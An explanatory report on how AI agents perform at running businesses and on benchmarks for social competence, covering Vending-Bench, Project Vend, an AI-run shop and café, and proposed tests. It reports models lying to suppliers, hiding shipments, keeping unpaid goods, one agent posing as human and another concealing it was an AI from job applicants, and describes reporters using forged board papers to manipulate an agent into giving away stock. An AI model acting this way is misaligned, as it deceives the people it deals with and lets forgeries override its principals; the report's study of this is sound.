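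Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded in the lab's September tests, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus invented histories of lower prices and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

The agents' instructions say that only the final bank balance counts, so a lie that saves money improves the score. In real trade, a supplier who catches a customer making up past prices may demand payment in advance or warn other suppliers. A high score may therefore reflect good bargaining, or tricks that would stop working once suppliers shared information. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark with vending machines at several sites, argues more generally that a final result reveals little about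 why an agent succeeded.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic put a similar agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge and an iPad for paying. The agent, which they named Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging system. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Willison quotes its instructions, which told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

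Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for Dutch specialities, but it lost money. The Decoder reported that it sold goods below cost and handed out discounts during the month-long test. Employees soon found that they could talk it into bad deals. They were especially keen on cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, which it sold them at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but thought that better tools and models could fix most of the failures.

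In the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. It also got better search, software for keeping track of customers and stock, and two other agents to work with, one that made merchandise and one that acted as chief executive, called Seymour Cash. The business opened machines in New York and London and largely stopped having weeks at a loss.

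Newer models probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up. According to MarketNews' *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's account, fixed procedures and price checks helped more than pressure from the chief executive. Requiring an agent to check its costs before it quotes a price prevents many bad discounts, even if the agent is as easy to persuade as before. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's agent could still be manipulated and still made legal errors.

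#### The newsroom machine

In late 2025, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* exploited this weakness. One agent ran a kiosk in their newsroom with a $1,000 budget, and another acted as chief executive. The kiosk's purchases included wine, a games console and a live fish, according to Futurism.

One reporter showed Claudius a forged document in which the company's mission included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's staff. She also produced fake notes from a board meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. The business went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

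A human shop manager might also have believed a well-made forgery, but would probably have called someone before giving away the stock. The chief executive agent was supposed to act as a check, but it had no better way of finding out who was on the board. Reporters trying to break the system are harder to deal with than ordinary customers, but anyone who handles other people's money has to expect occasional forgeries.

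### Andon Market

For the next experiment, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a company credit card and $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It manages the shop through security cameras, email and phone, while its human employees greet customers and restock the shelves.

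Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Sometimes it didn't tell them it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it might confuse candidates and put off good ones. That prediction is plausible, and Luna used its understanding of how applicants might react to withhold something many of them would have wanted to know before taking the job.

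The staff formally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

The practical errors began early. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones on sale. It tried to hire a painter who was in Afghanistan. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. In June two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy two mugs, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take their money. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which several payment links failed, and the mugs arrived broken.

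#### The first dismissal

In August Luna became the first AI manager known to have dismissed a human employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It warned the employee and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. A colleague still working at the shop confirmed the firing when Pirate Wires visited.

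Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The company stressed in its blog post that this was "a single event", as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) notes. Forgetting the policy explains only part of the delay. Luna kept issuing warnings about the lateness, and a manager doesn't need a written policy to see that 17 late shifts are a problem for whoever has to cover them. But managers can have worse faults than patience with an employee, and Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reported in September that the staff were content.

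Sources disagree about how much Luna does alone. A post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks a human "Board" when it gets stuck. The Next Web says every important decision has followed a human prompt. That seems too strong, since Luna chose the stock and interviewed the staff, but the dismissal did follow a human prompt. The shop had made no profit by August, and Schäfer's September report still described losses.

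### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. Mona began well, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff on LinkedIn, opening accounts with wholesalers and getting permits for outdoor tables, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. This is some of the better evidence that an agent can get things done through real institutions, although a permit office that requires a complete form is easier to deal with than an opponent.

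Mona was much worse at the daily ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid spoiled tomatoes, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. A barista told the news agency AFP that ordering wasn't Mona's "strong suit" (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*), and the staff put the strangest purchases on display.

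Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed some of this on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona forgets it. That could explain the repeated napkin orders but not the eggs, because Mona should have been able to check the kitchen's equipment at any time.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that by early May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, partly because of one-time set-up costs. Half a year later it was still not profitable. On most days in November it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of them the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the day's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). The $5,700 works out at over $200 a day, so sales have probably fallen since the first weeks, when the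 café was a novelty.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

The shop and the café had premises where people might walk in, but agents in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which appeared in December 2026, have to think of their own businesses and earn real money from them. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran the first 15 businesses, which included Same Day Funeral Programs and Santa Picked Up. Together the businesses had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and ten of them had sold nothing.

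New businesses often lose money at first, so these results may improve. But they suggest one reason profits are so much higher in the simulation. In Vending-Bench, a formula supplies customers as long as the machine contains popular products at reasonable prices, whereas a real business has to find strangers and give them a reason to buy.

### Which weaknesses have later models reduced?

| Weakness | Example | Later evidence |
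|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pressure | Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss | Losses became rare in phase two, largely thanks to price checks |
| Trusting the wrong people | Claudius accepted forged board papers | Anthropic still found it naive about impostors after phase two |
| Dishonesty | Opus 4.6 kept a refund it had promised | Uneven; the September models stopped colluding but still lied to suppliers |
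| Managing staff | Luna let lateness continue for months | No comparable result from a newer model |
| Poor memory | Luna lost the rota and its own policy | The best models work steadily through a simulated year |
| Poor practical judgement | Mona bought eggs without having a stove | Simulated profits have risen; the real businesses still lose money |

Memory shows the clearest improvement, and scaffolds can help with it. Luna still had its attendance policy on file and used it as soon as someone told it to look. If a scaffold had made Luna review its rules every Monday, it might have applied the policy without being told.

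Newer models have not become steadily more honest. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs judged Claude Opus 4.8 an improvement on its deceptive predecessors, and Fable 5 a step back. Greater ability gives an agent no reason to be more honest when lying is profitable, so honesty may depend more on how developers train each model than on its ability.

It is harder to tell whether newer models resist pressure better. A higher Vending-Bench score doesn't show that they do, because the simulated suppliers haggle and cheat but are less inventive than a newsroom full of reporters. Claudius and Luna were too soft on the people around them, while the agents in the simulation cheated their suppliers. The difference may come from the models or the instructions, or the agents may have guessed that no real supplier would suffer. If they did guess this, simulations will tend to make agents look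 tougher in business than they would be with people.

### Judging from two shops

Luna and Mona showed that an agent can recruit staff, find suppliers and open a business to the public. Their losses are much weaker evidence that AI manages badly, because nobody gave a human manager the same premises, budget and instructions. If half of all human managers would also have failed to make a profit in such premises by November, two out of two would fail a quarter of the time by chance. Luna's shop would need to earn $90,000 a year just to cover its rent, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit.

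The comparison with human managers works better for particular mistakes. Hardly any human manager would order 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and we don't need a control group to recognise that as a failure. But anecdotes are biased, because reporters repeat the stories about the eggs and the toilet seat covers and leave out the hundreds of sensible orders. Calculating an error rate would require a full record of the agents' decisions.

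People around the experiments also affect the results. Andon Labs can step in, as it did over the dismissal, and staff catch some errors before customers notice them, so the agent looks more capable than it would be alone. The company also signs the lease and employs the staff, because an agent lacks the legal standing to do so. Customers know they are visiting an experiment. Some come out of curiosity and buy something they wouldn't buy elsewhere, and others, like Anthropic's employees, try to trick the agent for fun. Neither group behaves like the regular customers a neighbourhood shop depends on.

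Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the attention too. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for the start-up. In September the company announced it was opening its platform to others. Such a platform is easier to sell if agents seem nearly ready to run businesses, though memorable failures help a company sell safety tests. Andon Labs's accounts are more credible because it has published plenty of evidence that its own agents lose money, but it still chooses what to publish.

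## How does this step compare in size with earlier benchmark gains?

The best result in the simulated vending business roughly doubled during 2026, but it rose by only 12 percentage points as a share of what Andon Labs thinks a good strategy would earn. Without a human score, nobody can say how much closer it came to the level of a human shopkeeper. Whether the improvement looks large depends on the measure chosen, as it does for the step from passing exams to acting in society.

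### Calendar time and human rank

The simplest way to compare these gains is by the time from a system's first real success to the human level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the test, estimates that specialists would score about 90% in their own subjects, so models came close in two and a half years. On the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, GPT-3.5's score and the first model score above the student average were published within three months of each other. The full gain took longer, because GPT-3.5 already scored twice what guessing would earn and the first real success must have come earlier.

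The calendar time a step takes also depends on how hard people work on it and what tools they have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing part of the research. A skill that takes one year to develop from now might therefore have taken two years in 2024, even though it is equally difficult.

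Ranking models by human percentile doesn't depend on dates, but it does depend on the comparison group, as the dispute over GPT-4's bar exam rank showed. Equal gains in score also don't produce equal gains in percentile. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation lifts an average candidate from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but a second equal gain lifts them only to the 98th. Percentiles also can't measure improvement beyond the best person in the group. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI already outranks everyone they assessed individually, so a far more persuasive AI would have the same rank.

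### Logits, and the Remote Labor Index

Researchers often convert a success rate p into logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 50% is 0 logits, and lower rates are negative. A rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 logits because it doubles the rare successes. A rise from 98% to 99% adds the same amount because it halves the rare failures. A rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

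On the Remote Labor Index, the test of complete freelance projects, the best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026. In logits, these are −3.66, −1.67 and −0.35, a rise of about 2.0 in the first eight months and 1.3 in the next four.

| Unit | First eight months | Next four months | Change in monthly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 13.3 | 25.5 | Almost four times as fast |
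| Logits | 2.0 | 1.3 | A third faster |
| Doublings of the rate | 2.7 | 1.4 | Almost unchanged |

Much of the apparent acceleration in the summer of 2026 comes from measuring progress by the percentage of projects that meet the standard. When a model fails nearly every project, a large improvement in its work may bring only a few more up to the standard. The same improvement brings up many more when about half already pass.

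Even the modest acceleration in logits is uncertain, because the starting figure is based on only six successful projects out of 240. With three more successes, the first rise would have been 1.6 logits, and with three fewer it would have been 2.7. The percentages are also a poor measure of how much paid work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues' projects are worth more than $140,000 in total. Their average value is almost $600 but the median is $200, so a few expensive projects must account for much of the total, yet the automation rate counts every project equally.

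Changes in scaffolds and budgets make the comparison even less exact. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2%, or −3.13 logits, in the older set-up. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored −2.40 and −1.67 logits with the same new scaffold but different budgets. About half of the rise from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 therefore came between the two models that shared a scaffold. The other half, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, reflects both a newer model and the improved set-up.

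### Time horizons

For the 2026 version of its time-horizon test, METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do many of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on every task several times and fits a curve. In the simple version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their baseline, the curve is:

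ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α is higher for better models, and β is the number of logits a model loses each time the task doubles in length. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. Such a model should complete about 86% of 16-minute tasks and 14% of 17-hour ones. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be only 26 minutes, so a model described as doing two-hour tasks may be dependable only on much shorter ones.

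In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 has a horizon of about three and a half minutes, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, five hours and 20 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every four months when measured from 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a description of 27 hours as about a working week, but it is less than four eight-hour days.

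#### How solid are the numbers?

METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January set that were at least eight hours long, and used estimates for the rest. Changing the tasks lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, measured soon afterwards, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to her forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

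The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertain human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks seem too short and could change the doubling time.

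A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take them two. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Measuring progress in hours instead of doublings is even worse. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if capability rose in proportion to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI.

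#### Messy tasks and other kinds of work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In its original study, METR rated the longer ones on 16 signs of messiness, such as irreversible mistakes, changing surroundings and opponents who exploit poor play. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved about as fast on the messier half as on the rest. This is a good reason to expect progress on messy work to continue. It is weaker evidence about the builder's dispute, which has nearly all of these features, because even the messier tasks had few of them.

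METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports similar exponential growth in other domains, from different starting levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no program can score. Success rates fell substantially when people judged the agents' work as a whole.

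The November update added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lawyer deciding whether to settle needs the same kind of judgement, though the weakness isn't specifically social, since these tasks involve no clients or opponents.

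Horizons are much shorter when measured on real work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with horizons that forecasters infer from models' general benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the inferred horizons are extrapolations. Staff may also give a model tasks that nobody could finish, an objection Naam discusses. But these problems alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

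Test conditions also affect the length of task a model can manage. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when models such as GPT-5.5 must answer without writing out any reasoning, they manage questions that take people only about three minutes, and that this horizon has doubled about once a year. The shorter horizon may be the relevant one for some conversations, such as telephone negotiations, which leave little time to reason before replying.

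The time horizon of a dispute isn't even clear. The builder's lawyer might do 60 hours of work over nine months and spend the rest of the time waiting for replies. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The lawyer's letters depend on earlier replies, so the dispute is one long task, but measuring it as 60 hours still leaves out the need to remember in September what someone promised in March.

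### Training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It is roughly six times the number of adjustable values in the model, multiplied by the number of words or word pieces it reads. One can measure the step between two models as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their compute, so a model with a hundred times as much compute is two steps ahead. Kearns reports that the largest training runs grew tenfold every five years before 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models, and tenfold every 1.2 years afterwards.

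Compute measures what developers put in, and the same amount now produces better performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark results to estimate how quickly better methods raise performance. Compute also doesn't account for scaffolds, and companies seldom publish compute figures for their leading models. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much extra training went into Fable 5.2's large gain on the Remote Labor Index.

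The research organisation Epoch AI instead puts many benchmarks on a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Single benchmarks soon become saturated, but a model that has taken two of them can link them, much as a runner who has competed in two races helps to compare the runners in each. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that the index combines 41 benchmarks in this way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

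score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI fits all three at once and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Logits from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a gain of 0.8 logits, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a gain of 2.0 logits. A large rise in logits on the Remote Labor Index might therefore mean that capability grew a lot, or that many of the projects become feasible at about the same level of capability.

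The ECI assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, differing only in position and steepness. One criticism, made in the forum post on the lack of a good y-axis, is that this assumption determines the size of each step. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect the choice of tests.

Adding people to the scale raises another problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places several levels of human ability on it, but calls a single axis for people and AI "arguably quite objectionable" because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so it tries four axes instead.

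The main problem with using the ECI to measure social competence is which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists GDPval and the Remote Labor Index alongside many tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and computer use, but hardly any tests that involve other people. A high ECI score doesn't even guarantee good office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

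### Earlier gains beside the nearest social measures

The table gives gains in logits for benchmarks scored by success rate, with multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing. The last seven rows are the closest available measures of social action, although the first two of those seven involve almost no contact with people.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Rise in logits | Human baseline |
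|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% (2020) | 86% (March 2023) | 2.6 | About 90% for specialists, an estimate |
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 50% (December 2022) | 76% (March 2023) | 1.4 | 68% for the average student |
| METR's software tasks | 3.5 minutes (March 2023) | 5 hours 20 minutes (November 2025) | Does not apply; 6.5 doublings | Human times define the scale |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 30% (July 2025) | 75% (June 2026) | 1.9 | About 72% |
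| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 3.3 | One freelancer's work per project |
| GDPval | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (2026) | 1.1 | One professional's work per task |
| Simulated vending business | $8,017 (early 2026) | $15,515 (September 2026) | Does not apply | Not measured |
| Hard SOTOPIA tasks, played with people | 4.9 out of 10 (2023) | Not measured | Unknown | 6.2 |
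| People naming a medical cause with a model's help | Under 34.5% (2024) | Not measured | Unknown | 47% without a model |
| Changing opinions in a written chat | 4.6 points ahead of debaters (2026) | Not measured | Unknown | 8.3 points, elite debaters |
| Handling a real dispute for months | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Not measured |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, rose by 3.3 logits in 13 months, while MMLU scores rose by 2.6 logits in two and a half years. If the Remote Labor Index kept that pace, it would reach 90% in about ten more months, but the pace may not continue because the remaining projects include kinds of work that agents have done poorly. The size of a gain in logits also depends on the benchmark's slope, so we can't safely conclude that the freelance gain was the larger step.

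OSWorld shows how easily a new test can change how close AI seems to human-level computer use. Clark reports that the best models went from about 30% to about 75% on the original version, where the median task takes a person two minutes. The median task in its successor, OSWorld 2.0, takes about 1.6 hours, and the best model in the first results completed 20.6% of the tasks. In mid-2026, computer use was therefore either at the human level or far from solved, depending on the version. Agents on the new version had the most trouble with hidden information, conflicting facts and changing requirements, all of which the builder's lawyer deals with every week.

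### Longer, different in kind, or further away?

In calendar time, this step has already taken longer than some earlier ones. Models took two and a half years to go from a weak score on MMLU to nearly the expert level. More than three and a half years have passed since GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and no published result shows general social competence, even at the level of an ordinary adult. But the MMLU period starts from a weak score on the same test, while this one starts from a pass on a different test. The length of the step also depends on the standard used for social competence. Models outscored most people on written tests of tact within about two years of passing the bar exam, so the step is long only if the standard includes acting through others for months.

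Putting two results on one scale assumes that they are comparable, so no unit can show that the step is different in kind. Steady gains on one kind of task and none on another would be better evidence. METR's results don't show that pattern, since agents kept improving on its messy tasks too. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warns that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. If social skill advanced more slowly for that reason, the cause could be a lack of good training signals rather than a difference in the kind of ability required.

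Measured as the gap between models and people today, the size of the step depends on the task. Models are ahead on written tests of emotional understanding and in short persuasive chats. On complete freelance projects, the best model is about 2.5 logits short of a 90% pass rate. The gap is unknown for running a shop or settling a dispute, because no people have done the same tasks under the same conditions as the models.

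For forecasting, the most important gap in the evidence is the lack of a time series. Calculating a rate of progress requires at least two results from different dates on the same broad set of interactions with real people, with the same tools and budget and a human score for comparison. The vending simulation has results from different dates but doesn't involve real people, and most trials with real people have results from only one date. The numbers in the table are therefore consistent with general social competence arriving in either 2027 or 2045.

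## What tests could measure general social competence?

Nobody has yet built a repeatable test of general social competence with real people, but several proposed tests would measure more than exams do. The most modest is an interview with a law professor, and one of the boldest has an AI try to make $1 million.

### An interview with a leading expert

The AI researcher Vinay Chaudhri proposed the "Sunstein test" in the journal *Nature* in October 2025. Briefly's *We need a new Turing test to assess AI's real-world knowledge* quotes the main idea, which is that an acclaimed legal scholar such as Cass Sunstein of Harvard would interview a model. The model would pass if it showed real mastery of the law, including the parts that are ambiguous or contradictory. Chaudhri worried about "proxy failure", in which a test measures the intended skill inaccurately. One of his examples is that models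 pass the Chartered Financial Analyst exam but do poorly on simple tasks for entry-level analysts.

An expert can ask a follow-up question when an answer seems superficial, so an interview would probably expose some shallow knowledge that an exam misses. But "mastery" doesn't define a pass mark, and two experts might disagree about the same interview. Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness* quotes a reply in *Nature* objecting that a small elite would end up deciding which AI tools people should trust. A larger panel would help with both problems, especially if its members also interviewed practising lawyers in writing without knowing which candidates were human.

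Even then, the test wouldn't measure most of social competence, because Sunstein wants nothing from the model and an interview can't show whether the model keeps its promises. No one seems to have published results from the test.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes a longer version of Turing's test, with expert judges and practical tasks such as placing online orders and building websites. The AI would pass if judges consistently couldn't tell it from a person. This covers more than an interview does, but it still relies on the judges' impressions. In Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall says it is "incredibly easy to fool people". Some users of ELIZA, a 1960s program that gave canned replies to key words, asked for private consultations with it.

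### Doing a job

In 2005 the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A system would pass the test for a given job by doing the work acceptably, and the share of human jobs that machines could do would measure progress towards human-level AI.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are the closest attempts to apply Nilsson's measure, but they leave out nearly all contact with clients and colleagues. The measure could also rise a lot without any gain in social skill, since machines might first take over jobs that involve little contact with people. And it excludes unpaid activities, such as planning a child's summer.

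In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test that someone could run in a week. An AI or a skilled professional would use a computer with internet access and video calls. A judge would design several days of work and keep the plan secret until the test began. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI would pass if it worked as well as the professional.

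Ng's plan is kept secret, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. The test also measures whether a system can learn a job from other people, which most benchmarks don't. However, one judge can try only a few jobs, and a test of a few days can't show what happens when a caller rings back a month later to complain. Ng suggested holding a competition, but no results seem to have appeared.

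### Making a million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing what an AI can achieve in the world by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months (Suleyman, 2023, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*). The AI would have to design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could still approve certain decisions, open the bank account and sign documents.

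In July 2023, Suleyman thought something like this might be two years away. Nobody has reported an AI passing such a test, and the shops and online businesses that agents have run so far have mostly lost money.

The instruction doesn't specify whether the $1 million is sales or profit. A shop with a 10% margin would earn only $100,000 on $1 million of sales. If the target is profit, hardly any human trader would pass, so an AI's failure would show little about how it compares with people. A single pass wouldn't show much either, because a company could launch 100 agents and announce only the one that got lucky. An agent could also make the money by deceiving its suppliers, as several models have done in the vending simulation.

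### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has experts place AI from 1 to 5 on a social interaction scale that covers seven dimensions. Three describe the social setting: whether the AI has a body, what it remembers about people, and whether it has an identity. The other four are skills in communication, emotion, social perception and social problem solving.

| Level | What the AI can do | Example |
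|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives scripted responses; its memory and identity never change | Detecting that somebody is present |
| 2 | Remembers events and adapts slightly; picks up emotion from tone and context | Recognising individuals |
| 3 | Reads body language, infers intentions and learns from past experience | Taking turns at an intersection |
| 4 | Understands motives and roles in a group; copes with ambiguity | Attracting a waiter's attention |
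| 5 | Fits into any social setting, adjusts at once and foresees problems | Learning new social norms |

The OECD intends level 5 to fully match human ability, so reaching it would count as passing. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts GPT-4o and similar models at level 2 as of November 2024. The experts credited them with strong social memory but noted that the models had no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO was also at level 2, with almost the opposite profile.

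The OECD put what AI could already do at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper ones, so level 2 doesn't mean that AI had covered two fifths of the distance. The scale also suits robots better than software, since a model that works by email can't attract a waiter's attention, however well it understands social situations. None of the five descriptions mentions bargaining over money, dealing with a court or keeping a promise. The OECD's separate problem-solving scale covers some of this, since its level 5 includes resolving conflicts and forming long-term relationships.

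The main limitation is that a model can't take this test. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that social interaction lacks formal assessments and that expert judgement is used instead. The standard for reaching a level isn't entirely clear either. The overview requires a system to have most of the abilities at that level, while the methods chapter says that AI at that level has all of them, though any one system may lack some.

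The OECD planned to publish its first update in early 2026 and develop new tests in 2027. Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* shows that the OECD was still collecting evidence for updates in 2026. No newer rating of social interaction seems to have appeared.

#### Which jobs are furthest from current AI?

The OECD (2026) has since compared AI's levels in all nine of the OECD's domains with the levels that different occupations require. Its "capability gap index" is higher when AI is further from what a job demands. The gap is smallest for office and administrative work, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* puts the index at 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal work and teaching, and 6.4 for community and social services.

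The legal figure fits the idea that passing the bar exam leaves most of a lawyer's job untested. But the index also includes vision, robotics and other abilities, so it isn't a measure of social distance. Sales, for example, has a small gap even though many salespeople talk to customers all day. The index also compares jobs at a single point in time, so it can't show whether AI's social skill has improved since 2024.

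### Does Google DeepMind's framework test social cognition?

Google DeepMind's framework (Burnell et al.) includes social cognition as one of ten faculties but doesn't test it. The framework divides it into reading social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

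To help fill the gaps, DeepMind held a contest in spring 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes and five tracks, including one on social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the track on executive functions, such as planning and self-control. Entrants had a month to submit tests that could run on a range of models. These constraints leave little room for tests that involve real opponents or lasting relationships.

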